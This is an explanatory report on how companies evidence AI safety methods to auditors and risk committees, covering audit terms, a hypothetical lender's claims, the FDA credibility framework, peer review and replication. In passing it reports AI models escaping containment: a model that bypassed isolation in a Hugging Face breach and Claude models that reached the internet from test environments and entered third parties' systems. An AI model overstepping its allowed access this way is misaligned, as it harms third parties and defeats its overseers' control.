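# Evidence standards for defending AI safety methods to auditors and risk committees

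## Who asks for the evidence, and what they are entitled to

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on safety methods, measures meant to keep it from causing harm. For example, a developer trains a chatbot to refuse when someone asks how to make a poison. A bank puts a filter between its assistant and the public to keep one customer's account number from reaching another. An insurance office has an employee read each letter an AI system drafts before it goes out. Directors, auditors, customers and insurers want to know whether such measures work. Evidence standards are the rules and professional habits that guide what a company shows them and whether they accept it. Most of these standards come from older fields, chiefly financial auditing, product certification and the control of risk models in banks, and their use on AI is recent and in places improvised.

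A company's first answer is often a list of the methods it uses, which doesn't show whether they work. Suppose a lender's customer-service assistant runs on an outside developer's model and handles 40,000 conversations a month. An output filter checks each reply before the customer sees it and blocks any that break the lender's rules, such as a promise of a payment holiday the lender doesn't offer. Last month the filter blocked 310 replies, all correctly. If the assistant wrote 320 bad replies, the filter caught 97% of them. If it wrote 3,100, the filter caught 10%, and 2,790 bad replies reached customers. The filter's log would be identical in both cases, so someone has to examine the replies it let through.

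The same gap exists at the companies that build the most capable models. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the leading laboratories have guardrails against malicious activity, but that these do not always work. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Before the breach, OpenAI could truthfully have listed that mechanism among its safety methods.

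### The names of the checks

A claim is a statement about a safety method that evidence could show to be false. It specifies the method's conditions of use and a threshold. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, given to someone who did not produce the evidence. Six terms describe the work that can lead to assurance, and people use them so loosely that a buyer can pay for one kind of work and believe they have another.

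| Term | Meaning | Example from the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Technical testing of what a model or system does | Engineers send the assistant 2,000 test questions and count the replies that break the rules |
| Validation | A check, by people who did not build the system, that it is sound and works for its intended use | The lender's model risk team asks whether those questions resemble what customers in arrears really write |
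| Audit | An examination against stated criteria by someone independent of the work, ending in a reported conclusion | An outside firm compares a sample of human-review records with the lender's written review policy and reports the gaps |
| Attestation | A practitioner's signed conclusion on another party's statement, under professional standards | An accounting firm signs an opinion on the developer's statement that its security controls worked from January to June |
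| Certification | A body's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard | A certification body issues the developer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI |
| Accreditation | Official recognition that a certifying or testing body is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body assesses the certification body and recognises it for that work |

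In these examples, only the engineers need to question the assistant. The audit firm could finish its work without opening the assistant, because the criteria concern records of human review. The certificate covers how the developer manages AI in general, and the accreditation concerns the certifier. A director who hears "audited" therefore needs to ask what the auditor examined and against which criteria.

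Checks also differ by the checker's stake in the result. In a first-party check, a company examines its own work. In a second-party check, a customer, or someone else with an interest in using the product, examines the supplier, as when the lender sends its own testers to the developer. In a third-party check, the examiner is neither supplier nor user. The company under examination commonly pays the third party, so the examiner may still not be free to report bad news.

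### The three lines and the board

Many large companies organise their internal checking around the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. At the invented lender, the first line is the customer-service team and the engineers who run the filter. They own the risk and operate the controls. The second line, made up of risk management, compliance and model validation, sets limits and challenges the engineers' figures. The third line, internal audit, examines the work of both groups and reports to a board committee, which gives it some protection from the managers it criticises. To an outsider, all of this is still first-party checking because the same company employs everyone involved.

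External auditors and the risk committee are outside these lines. The risk committee is the group of directors that oversees risk and receives the auditors' reports. In some companies, the audit committee or a safety committee does this instead.

Their powers to demand evidence vary a good deal. Directors can question any manager, ask for any test result, and pay for outside work when they doubt an answer. Internal auditors have a board-approved charter that gives them access to records and systems. The external auditor of a company's accounts may have a legal right to evidence. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, for example, the auditor may inspect the company's books at any time and require its staff to explain them. An outside evaluator of an AI system rarely has comparable rights. Outsiders other than regulators generally see only what their contract allows.

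An auditor who cannot get the necessary evidence can say so in the report and qualify or withhold the opinion. Such a report gives the committee important information about the safety method, or at least about the people who run it.

### Enough evidence, and how much confidence

Financial auditors need "sufficient appropriate evidence" before they sign off. The International Standards on Auditing, which auditors in many countries follow, define sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality. Quality depends on whether the evidence bears on the claim in question (relevance) and whether the auditor has good reason to trust its source (reliability). The higher the risk of a serious error, the more evidence the auditor needs. Better evidence reduces the quantity needed, but more evidence does not make up for poor quality.

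Auditors also use rules of thumb to judge how reliable evidence is. They generally prefer evidence from outside the company to evidence from within it, their own observations to what somebody told them, and documents to recollections.

Suppose the invented lender's engineers have tested the filter on 50,000 messages in English, but the claim covers customers who write in Spanish. The test is large but barely relevant to the claim. A slide from the filter's vendor reporting a 99% detection rate may be relevant, but it is less reliable because the vendor wrote it and gains from it. Now suppose the auditor draws 20 bad replies at random from real conversations in both languages, and the filter catches all of them. That evidence is relevant and reliable, but there is too little of it. A filter that misses one bad reply in twenty would still catch all 20 about 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied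 by itself 20 times). If the auditor drew 100 replies, the same filter would catch them all less than 1% of the time.

An auditor can give either of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor words the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the filter met the stated criteria in all material respects". Limited assurance rests on less work, often mainly interviews and a check of the figures for oddities. The auditor words this conclusion negatively, along the lines of "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the filter did not meet the criteria". Audits of annual accounts give reasonable assurance, while reviews of half-year figures typically give limited assurance. American accountants call an engagement that gives reasonable assurance an examination and one that gives limited assurance a review.

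A hurried reader can easily mistake the second kind of sentence for the first. Neither is a guarantee, because auditors work from samples and people sometimes hide things. Both also depend on criteria set beforehand. Technical evaluations of AI models usually carry neither label, so a committee has to work out for itself how much confidence the testing justifies.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

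On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to set up an arrangement of roughly this kind. President Donald Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

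The companies were under pressure. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into third parties' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from earlier that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

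The text is short, about a page plus signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of its wording and gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, are to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they act as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
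2. An internal checking team. The team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator", who makes an independent assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board. It oversees the work and receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators. It also makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

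These layers clearly resemble the three lines, but match them only loosely. The internal team in the second layer does work that many companies split between risk oversight and internal audit. The word "or" in the third layer means a company could hire either a technical laboratory to attack the model or an audit firm to read the governance records, and so get only one of these checks.

The phrase "as intended" narrows the question too. Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation, and a badly designed control can still operate as intended. At the invented lender, a filter that looks only for offensive language would pass such an assessment while letting through every false promise of a payment holiday. The third layer's wording also sets no level of assurance, so a company could meet it with something closer to a review than a full examination.

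The accord is voluntary and, as Mascellino notes, creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and Trump spoke of a board of about ten people to oversee the effort. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as formalized self-regulation and reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

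Academics disagreed about its worth. Rugaber and colleagues quote two from the University of Southern California. Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering, saw a balance between regulation and room to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and changing the race between developers would reduce the risks.

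Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. For a developer that already had controls, the main addition is a public promise to let an outsider assess them and to report the results to directors.

#### The dates

At first the promise had no timetable. Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026, and the White House then published dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives those dates.

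| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards that those controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of directors to review compliance |

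According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim to" have the board committee meet. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

Each company is to hire its auditor a month before the deadline for its minimum standards, which would supply the most obvious audit criteria. Unless a company finishes its standards early, the auditor will have little to audit against or will have to help write the criteria, which would compromise the later audit. The board committees may also hold their first meetings before any external auditor has reported. Directors could then review only plans and the company's own tests, and they would do well to record that they had no other evidence.

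#### Who counts as independent

The most specific published objection to the accord comes from Desai (2026), who argues in *Schellman CEO* that it calls for independent assessments without stating who is qualified to make them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of an assessment firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report. If the firm helped to design the controls, its objectivity is in doubt, and if the scope left out major risks, customers may mistake a limited finding for a verdict on the whole system. Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' quality, with accreditation where appropriate.

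Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and the article discloses this. Stricter rules on who may assess would probably bring such a firm business. This interest is more reason to question the remedies than the diagnosis, because anyone can check the diagnosis against the third layer, which uses "independent" without defining it. Desai also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system, which does not obviously favour the firm. The older assurance professions have tests of independence, and laboratories have some experience of letting outside evaluators in, but the accord does not bind its signatories to either.

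### Companies that only buy AI

The invented lender did not sign the White House accord. Its model developer may have, but under the accord the external auditor's report goes to the developer's board, and none of the four layers gives customers a right to see it. Even a full report would cover the developer's controls but not the instructions, documents and filter that the lender has added. The lender uses the combined system with people who are behind on their loans. Someone has to test that combination, and the lender is usually the only party able to arrange it.

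The lender's financial auditor will still ask about the assistant once it can affect the accounts. Suppose the assistant may waive late fees of up to $40 and did so 1,500 times last quarter. Up to $60,000 of income then depends on the control that stops it from waiving more, and the auditor will want evidence that the control worked throughout the quarter. The auditor has no such reason to ask whether the assistant's tone is suitable for a customer in distress. A clean opinion on the accounts is therefore no evidence that it is, and the risk committee has to get that evidence elsewhere.

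Business customers ask for evidence through contracts and questionnaires. A retailer that offers the lender's credit at its checkout might want test results, a list of past incidents and the right to send its own examiners, and it is entitled to whatever it negotiated. The lender can put similar questions to its developer. Desai suggests that a buyer find out who carried out any assessment, what expertise they had, which safeguards they covered and what they left out. The lender should ask for assessment reports, and for notice of changes to the model, before signing, while it still has some bargaining power.

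Insurers ask for evidence when a policy begins or comes up for renewal. They may want to know which AI systems deal with the public and how those systems are controlled. In many jurisdictions, an insurer can reduce or refuse a claim if the policyholder misstated something material in its answers. If the lender writes that its filter prevents false promises to customers, but has only a log of 310 blocked replies to support this, the insurer could dispute the lender's cover after the first serious complaint.

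## Wording the claim and deciding how much evidence it needs

Suppose the lender tells its insurer that its filter prevents false promises. Read literally, the statement is disproved by a single false promise, and one will surely get through. If "prevents" is read loosely as "usually prevents", no result could disprove it. "The assistant is safe" has the same problem and covers even more. The lender has to replace such statements with precise claims before anyone runs a test.

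### The lender's claim

The invented lender has now opened its assistant to all its customers, and the assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month instead of 40,000. It still runs on a bought-in model, and the lender relies on three safety methods:

- Safety training. The model's developer trained it to decline harmful requests and avoid bad advice.
- An output filter, bought from another vendor. It now also flags doubtful replies.
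- Human review. When the filter flags a reply, the conversation pauses until an employee has read it and released or corrected the reply. This happens in about 2% of conversations, or 20,000 a month.

The lender wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations give a customer harmful financial advice. That is much better than "the assistant is safe", but two honest people could still disagree about whether a test result contradicts it. The table compares a bad wording of each part of the claim with a good one.

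| Part of the claim | Badly worded | Well worded (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our assistant" | The developer's model release of 1 October 2026, with the lender's present instructions, documents, filter settings and review procedure |
| Use | "Helping customers" | Answering written questions about existing personal loans, including what to do when a customer cannot pay |
| Users | "The public" | Adult borrowers who write in English or Spanish |
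| Harm | "Bad advice" | Advice that would cost a customer who followed it $25 or more, or put a missed payment on their credit record, when the lender's written policy would have spared them |
| Threshold | "Very rarely" | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, counting only what reaches the customer after filtering and review |
| Confidence | "Our tests show" | 95%: if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the test would have at most a 5% chance of supporting the claim |
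| Assumptions | None | Customers ask much the same mix of questions as in the test; the developer does not change the model; reviewers are on duty whenever the assistant is |

Small changes in wording can greatly change how much harm the claim allows. If the lender counted replies instead of conversations, and a conversation had eight replies on average, the same "1 in 1,000" would allow 8,000 harmful replies a month, possibly to 8,000 different customers. It also matters where the lender counts. If employees read flagged conversations the next morning, the advice would already have reached the customer, so their review could not count towards this claim.

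An average can also hide a higher rate of harm among the people most at risk. Suppose customers in arrears account for 50,000 of the million conversations and receive nearly all the harmful advice. The lender could meet its threshold while giving harmful advice in almost 1 in 50 of those customers' conversations. It should write a separate claim for these customers, with its own threshold.

Directors should see the threshold as a number of people. A rate below 1 in 1,000 can still mean up to 999 customers a month. A director who finds that unacceptable should object before the test, while the lender can still narrow what the assistant does.

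The 95% covers only the luck of which conversations were in the test. It doesn't cover the risk that an assumption is wrong, for example because the developer quietly replaced the model. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, treat confidence as a property of the evidence. They illustrate this with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. One introduced the model by random allocation so that it could compare results with earlier care, recorded when clinicians overruled the model, and watched for changes in its performance. Only this hospital can defend its decision to use the model, because the other has nothing but the accuracy figure.

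### Fixing the threshold before the test

Srivastava and Sah propose acting only if confidence that the action is warranted, given the evidence, exceeds a threshold. They write this as Conf(D | E) > τ(D), where D is the decision and E the evidence. The threshold τ rises with the stakes and depends on whether wrongly going ahead or wrongly holding back would be worse. They let the organisation choose the threshold but require it to do so before judging the evidence. They don't offer a tested way to calculate confidence, so the rule serves more to structure a committee's judgement than to calculate its decision.

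The lender has to set in advance both the harm rate in its claim and the strength of evidence it will require before relying on that claim.

Suppose the lender tests 10,000 conversations and finds harmful advice in 14. That is 1.4 in 1,000, so the claim fails. With no written threshold, the team could announce that 2.5 in 1,000 had been acceptable all along, and the result would support that claim at 95% confidence. With a threshold but no written definition of harm, the team could decide that ten of the 14 replies were merely unhelpful, leaving four, which would support the original claim. Or it could repeat the test until the system passed. A system right at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that has worked on a product for a year will find reasons to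 read borderline replies kindly.

If a threshold or definition turns out to be wrong, the lender may change it, provided it records the change and the reason, keeps the failed result on file and tests again on new conversations. Someone accountable for the risk should set the threshold, not one of the engineers whose work is being tested.

The lender will find few outside sources for the number. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that many approaches to evaluating AI lack concrete standards to judge a system against, so the lender has to argue for its own figure. It could start from the total harm. If harmful advice costs a customer $80 on average, 1,000 cases a month cost customers $80,000, which the lender could find and repay. It could also compare the assistant with its call-centre staff by measuring how often they give harmful advice.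 That comparison makes the assistant look a little better than it is, because one employee's misunderstanding affects only that employee's callers, while the assistant may repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks the same question.

### How the FDA scales evidence to risk

Answers about missed payments need more testing than answers about opening times, because mistakes in them are more serious. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has proposed a seven-step method for deciding how much evidence an AI model needs. It appears in the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The method aims to establish "credibility", meaning evidence-based trust in a model's performance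 in a particular context of use.

In step 1, the company states the question the model will help to answer. In step 2, it defines the context of use, which covers what the model does, how people will use its output, and what other evidence they will have. In step 3, it rates the model's risk by judging model influence and decision consequence separately. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence combines the severity and probability of a bad outcome from a wrong decision. The FDA works through these steps for two hypothetical drugs, and the last column applies them to the invented lender.

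| | Drug A | Drug B | The lender's assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can safely go home after a dose, instead of staying 24 hours in hospital? | Do the vials contain the right volume? | What should this customer hear about repaying a loan? |
| Context of use | The model alone sorts participants by their risk of a life-threatening reaction | The model checks images of every vial; staff also measure a sample from each batch | The assistant answers alone in 98% of conversations; an employee checks the rest |
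| Model influence | High | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | High | High | Medium for most customers, high for those in arrears |
| Model risk | High | Medium | Medium to high |

Adding a check doesn't reduce the decision consequence, because a company has to rate the consequence without regard to how it uses the model. A check reduces the model's influence, as it does for Drug B. Drug B's manufacturer measures a representative sample from every batch, so it has a chance of noticing when the camera system fails. The lender's human reviewers don't provide the same benefit, because they see only the conversations that the filter flags. To get that benefit, the lender would also have to send them some unflagged conversations chosen at random.

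Step 4 is the plan for establishing credibility, which describes the model, the data used to develop it, its training and how the company will test it. The test data must be independent of the development data, for instance from a different clinical trial. Every performance figure needs a confidence interval, a range that shows its uncertainty. Where a person works with the model, the FDA wants the company to test the two together. For the lender, this means testing the filter together with reviewers who have their normal workload, since an employee with 200 flagged conversations to clear may approve replies that a rested one would correct.

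The risk rating from step 3 determines how demanding the plan is. The FDA may request minimal information for a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may request everything on its list and more, and it expects stricter acceptance criteria. It strongly encourages companies to discuss the rating and the plan with it before they start.

The company carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results in step 6, including every departure from the plan. In step 7, the company and the FDA decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If the evidence falls short, the FDA lists five ways forward, which the lender could adapt as follows:

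1. Reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. An employee approves every answer about missed payments.
2. Test more rigorously, or add development data. The lender commissions a larger test of the cases that went wrong.
3. Add controls to reduce the risk. The assistant sends a written summary that customers can check and dispute before they act.
4. Change the modelling approach. The assistant selects from approved answers instead of composing its own.
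5. Reject or revise the context of use. Customers in arrears go straight to staff.

A model's performance can change as the data it receives change, so the FDA expects companies to monitor it and to repeat some of the earlier steps after a significant change.

The method's main gap is that the draft contains no figures for how much evidence a medium or high rating requires, and both of the FDA's examples stop after step 3. Drug companies can fill that gap by talking to the FDA. The lender may have no regulator willing to comment on its plan, so someone at the lender who didn't build the assistant has to challenge both the rating and the plan.

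The framework is also still a draft. Comments closed in April 2025, and *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* (Henderson) describes the framework as unfinished more than a year later. The agency's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, lists it as a draft, and no final version had appeared by early December 2026. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer have left the pace of its AI work uncertain. Even a final version would be a recommendation, and companies could use another approach that satisfied the law. The lender can therefore say that it has adapted the FDA's draft method, but not that it complies with an FDA standard.

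### What carries over to language models

Evidence for AI safety methods can also be tied to a context of use, but that context is harder to limit. Drug A's model sorts people into two groups, whereas a customer can ask the lender's assistant anything, including whether to cash in a pension to clear a loan. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA's Aldo Badano listed such open-ended inputs and outputs among the reasons it is difficult to define the intended use of a generative AI device. Writing "existing personal loans only" in the claim doesn't stop customers from asking about pensions, so the lender has to test whether the assistant declines such questions or include its answers in the evaluation.

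A buyer also can't get much of the information in step 4. The lender didn't train the model and probably can't describe its training data. It therefore can't be sure that the data didn't include a public set of test questions. If it did, a good score may show only that the model has seen the answers.

The FDA addressed several of these problems in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Covington explains in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath) by itself. Developers could voluntarily give the FDA information about their models for manufacturers to cite. The lender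 has no similar arrangement and depends on its contract with the developer.

The paper keeps consequence as one measure of risk but replaces influence with what the software does, from giving information, through steering the user towards an action, to acting by itself. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) contains further details that suit the lender's case:

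- The FDA would judge how strongly an answer directs the user by its substance. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the answer less directive, and "this is not financial advice" should not help the lender either.
- Testers would follow realistic conversations over many turns, because a chat that starts with information can drift into directing action. This is another reason for the lender to count whole conversations.
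- Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as harm. An assistant that refused every question would meet the lender's claim perfectly, so the lender needs a second claim about how many customers get a correct and useful answer.
- The people who grade the answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The same would apply to a language model used as a grader.

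The FDA is also considering a higher rating for functions that patients use directly. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that people without expertise are less able to recognise errors. The lender's customers are in the same position, which is a reason to treat a wrong answer as more consequential than one from a tool that advises trained staff. But Covington points out that the new paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny each combination of activity and consequence would bring, a gap the earlier draft also had.

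The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's launch if monitoring afterwards is closer. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices to market, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch examines one version of a model at one moment, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. This is a reasonable argument, but users are harmed until the monitoring catches the failure. Suppose a fault makes the lender's assistant give harmful advice in 5 of every 1,000 conversations, and the lender takes half a month to notice. At full volume, about 2,500 customers receive that advice. In a pilot of 20,000 conversations a month, about 50 do, and the lender can telephone each of them.

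## Weighing the research behind a method

The vendor of the invented lender's output filter has sent a brochure describing the filter as "built on peer-reviewed research" and stating that it stops "over 95% of attacks" and refuses "only 0.05% of harmless requests". Each phrase can be traced to Anthropic's published work on its own filters, but the phrases describe different systems in different tests, none of which involved a loan. Before paying for its own test, the lender needs to know how much of this research it can rely on.

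### What reviewers check

Most machine-learning research appears at conferences. Authors submit a paper, usually three or four other researchers score it, the authors reply, and a more senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. The reviewers consider whether the idea is new, whether the experiments make fair comparisons and whether the results support the conclusions. They seldom rerun an experiment or try the method on a model released since the authors finished. Some experiments they cannot rerun, such as those on a company's private customer traffic. ICML, one of the largest conferences, gave its reviewers four weeks in 2026, and *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) assumes about three hours of work per review.

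Peer review means that a few specialists read the paper and found it sound and interesting enough to publish. A committee can't infer from this that anyone has independently checked the numbers, or that the method works on the models now on sale.

Whether specialist reviewers accept a paper depends partly on which specialists review it. In 2021, NeurIPS, a large conference, sent some papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23% of them, according to *APRES* (2026). *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports 25.9% for a similar experiment in 2014. These percentages understate the disagreement about accepted papers, because both committees reject most papers. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers and they disagreed about 23%, each would have rejected 46% of the papers the other accepted.

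The conferences have also grown fast. ICLR reviewed 4,833 papers for 2023 and 40,458 for 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a simulation to its public first-round scores. In the simulation, a second set of reviewers picked 56% of the papers the first set had picked in 2023 but only 47% in 2027, when picking at random would give 32%. A paper in the top tenth was rejected one time in four. "Top" here means only that many reviewers would have liked the paper, so the simulation can't show how many accepted findings are true.

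The reviews themselves may be no worse than before. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the median quality of reviews at computer science conferences. This is compatible with the simulation, because Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more in 2025 than in 2023. But by 2025 more papers sat close to the cutoff, where small differences of opinion decide the outcome. A committee should therefore give acceptance modest weight and shouldn't dismiss a study merely because a conference rejected it.

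### Evidence outside the conferences

Suppliers often call any technical document "research", though the checks before publication differ greatly.

| Document | Who checks it first | What it is good for | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | A few outside researchers, who read it | Enough detail to criticise the method | The tested system may be out of date, and authors can add results after the reviews |
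| Preprint, a paper put online before or without review | Usually only the authors and their employer | The same detail, months earlier | Later versions may change the results |
| System card or risk report, a developer's account of its models, tests and safeguards | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers | Evidence about current models, including failures | The developer decides what to test and what to disclose |
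| Company blog post | The developer's staff | A readable summary, and sometimes later corrections | Figures tend to lose their conditions |

There is a good case against waiting for peer review. ICML took three months from submission to decision in 2026, on top of the time needed to write the paper. Large developers now release models every month or so. A lender that accepted only reviewed studies would mostly read about models its supplier had already replaced.

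Developers' own documents also contain evidence that reviewers could not have obtained. One example is Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026. The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of such reports, but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the report and had not done so.

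A committee should read the developer's documents, but trust an admission of failure in them more than a reassurance, because the developer had a reason to leave the failure out.

### Whether anyone has repeated the result

In a replication, other people repeat a study to see whether they get much the same result. In research on language models, this often fails at the first step. Fucci and Bauer (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, looked at 85 articles from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Only 18 both used OpenAI's models and provided their research materials. Fucci and Bauer tried to replicate those 18, but only five were usable, and they could not fully reproduce any of the five.

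Some conferences award badges to papers that share their code and data. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a study of 640 papers, found that a badge often shows that the files exist but doesn't guarantee that they run correctly. The study concerns software engineering, and safety research could be better or worse.

Broad conclusions seem to hold up better than exact figures when studies are rechecked. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes an attempt to reanalyse the data from 180 published studies with a language model. After some exclusions, the model reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases but recovered the original effect size in only 24%. For a subset rechecked by human analysts, the figures were 83% and 28%. The lender might reasonably believe that a filter helped in a test but doubt that it would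 catch exactly 95% again. The experiment also suggests that rechecking is getting cheaper, so suppliers have less excuse for never having had it done.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a replication doesn't have to match the original word for word. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends reporting the exact model version, prompt, settings and date, running the task several times, and deciding beforehand how close the new result must be to the original. One suggested margin is two standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary between runs. If a filter caught 95% of bad replies on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a repeat that caught 94% would count as a replication, but one that caught 88% would not.

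### Whether the test measures the right thing

A result can replicate and still mislead. Suppose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) measures "financial safety" with multiple-choice questions from an exam for financial advisers. A model that scores 96% knows the rules, but it may still agree with a worried customer who wrongly writes that missing one payment does no harm. Such a benchmark lacks what researchers call construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what people want to know.

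Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmarks for language models meet this standard. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. Keyword searches and screening by a language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts then selected and assessed 445. Conference reviewers had accepted all of them. Bean and colleagues found that:

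- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one of their examples of a disputed term.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

The percentages are approximate because two experts who assessed the same 46 papers agreed moderately, scoring about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample stops at 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better.

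The lender can turn Bean and colleagues' recommendations into questions for its vendor. How does the benchmark define harmful advice, and what does it leave out? Did its makers choose the questions to represent what customers ask, or because they were easy to get? Could a model lose marks for something irrelevant, such as answering in the wrong format?

### Grading the support

A committee can grade a piece of research on a five-step ladder. This is a working tool, not a published standard.

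| Step | Support | What it adds | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier's statement | Somebody has committed to a claim | There is nothing to examine |
| 2 | The developer's own study | A method and figures that others can criticise | The developer chose the test and gains from the result |
| 3 | A reviewed study | Outside specialists have read it | Nobody else has repeated the experiment |
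| 4 | An independent replication | People with no stake in the method got a similar result | Their system and users may differ from the buyer's |
| 5 | A replication on the organisation's own system | The result holds where the organisation will rely on it | The test may be too small, or staff may want the product to pass |

The grade applies to a particular figure, since one paper can contain both well-supported and weak results. The lender can also go straight to step 5 without waiting for a published replication. It then decides in its own test plan how many conversations it needs.

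A high step doesn't make up for a poor fit to the intended use. Suppose several independent laboratories confirm that a filter blocks 95% of requests for help with chemical weapons. The filter's vendor has also tested it on 400 messages from another lender's customers in arrears, and it caught 80% of the wrong answers about repayments. The laboratories' result is on step 4 and the vendor's study is on step 2, but the vendor's study is more useful to the invented lender. Further replications of the laboratories' result wouldn't make the lender any surer that the filter catches wrong answers about repayments.

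The committee should therefore record fit separately from the step and never combine the two into one score. If it scored each from 1 to 5 and added them, the weapons result might get 4 for its step and 1 for fit, and the repayments study 2 for its step and 3 for fit. Both would total 5, although only the repayments study bears on the lender's claim.

### An example: constitutional classifiers

The research behind the vendor's brochure concerns constitutional classifiers, which are AI filters that Anthropic trains to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers write a "constitution" of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. A language model generates many example conversations from these rules, and the researchers train the filters on them. In the first version, one filter checked the user's message and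 another checked the model's reply as it appeared, stopping the reply if it became harmful.

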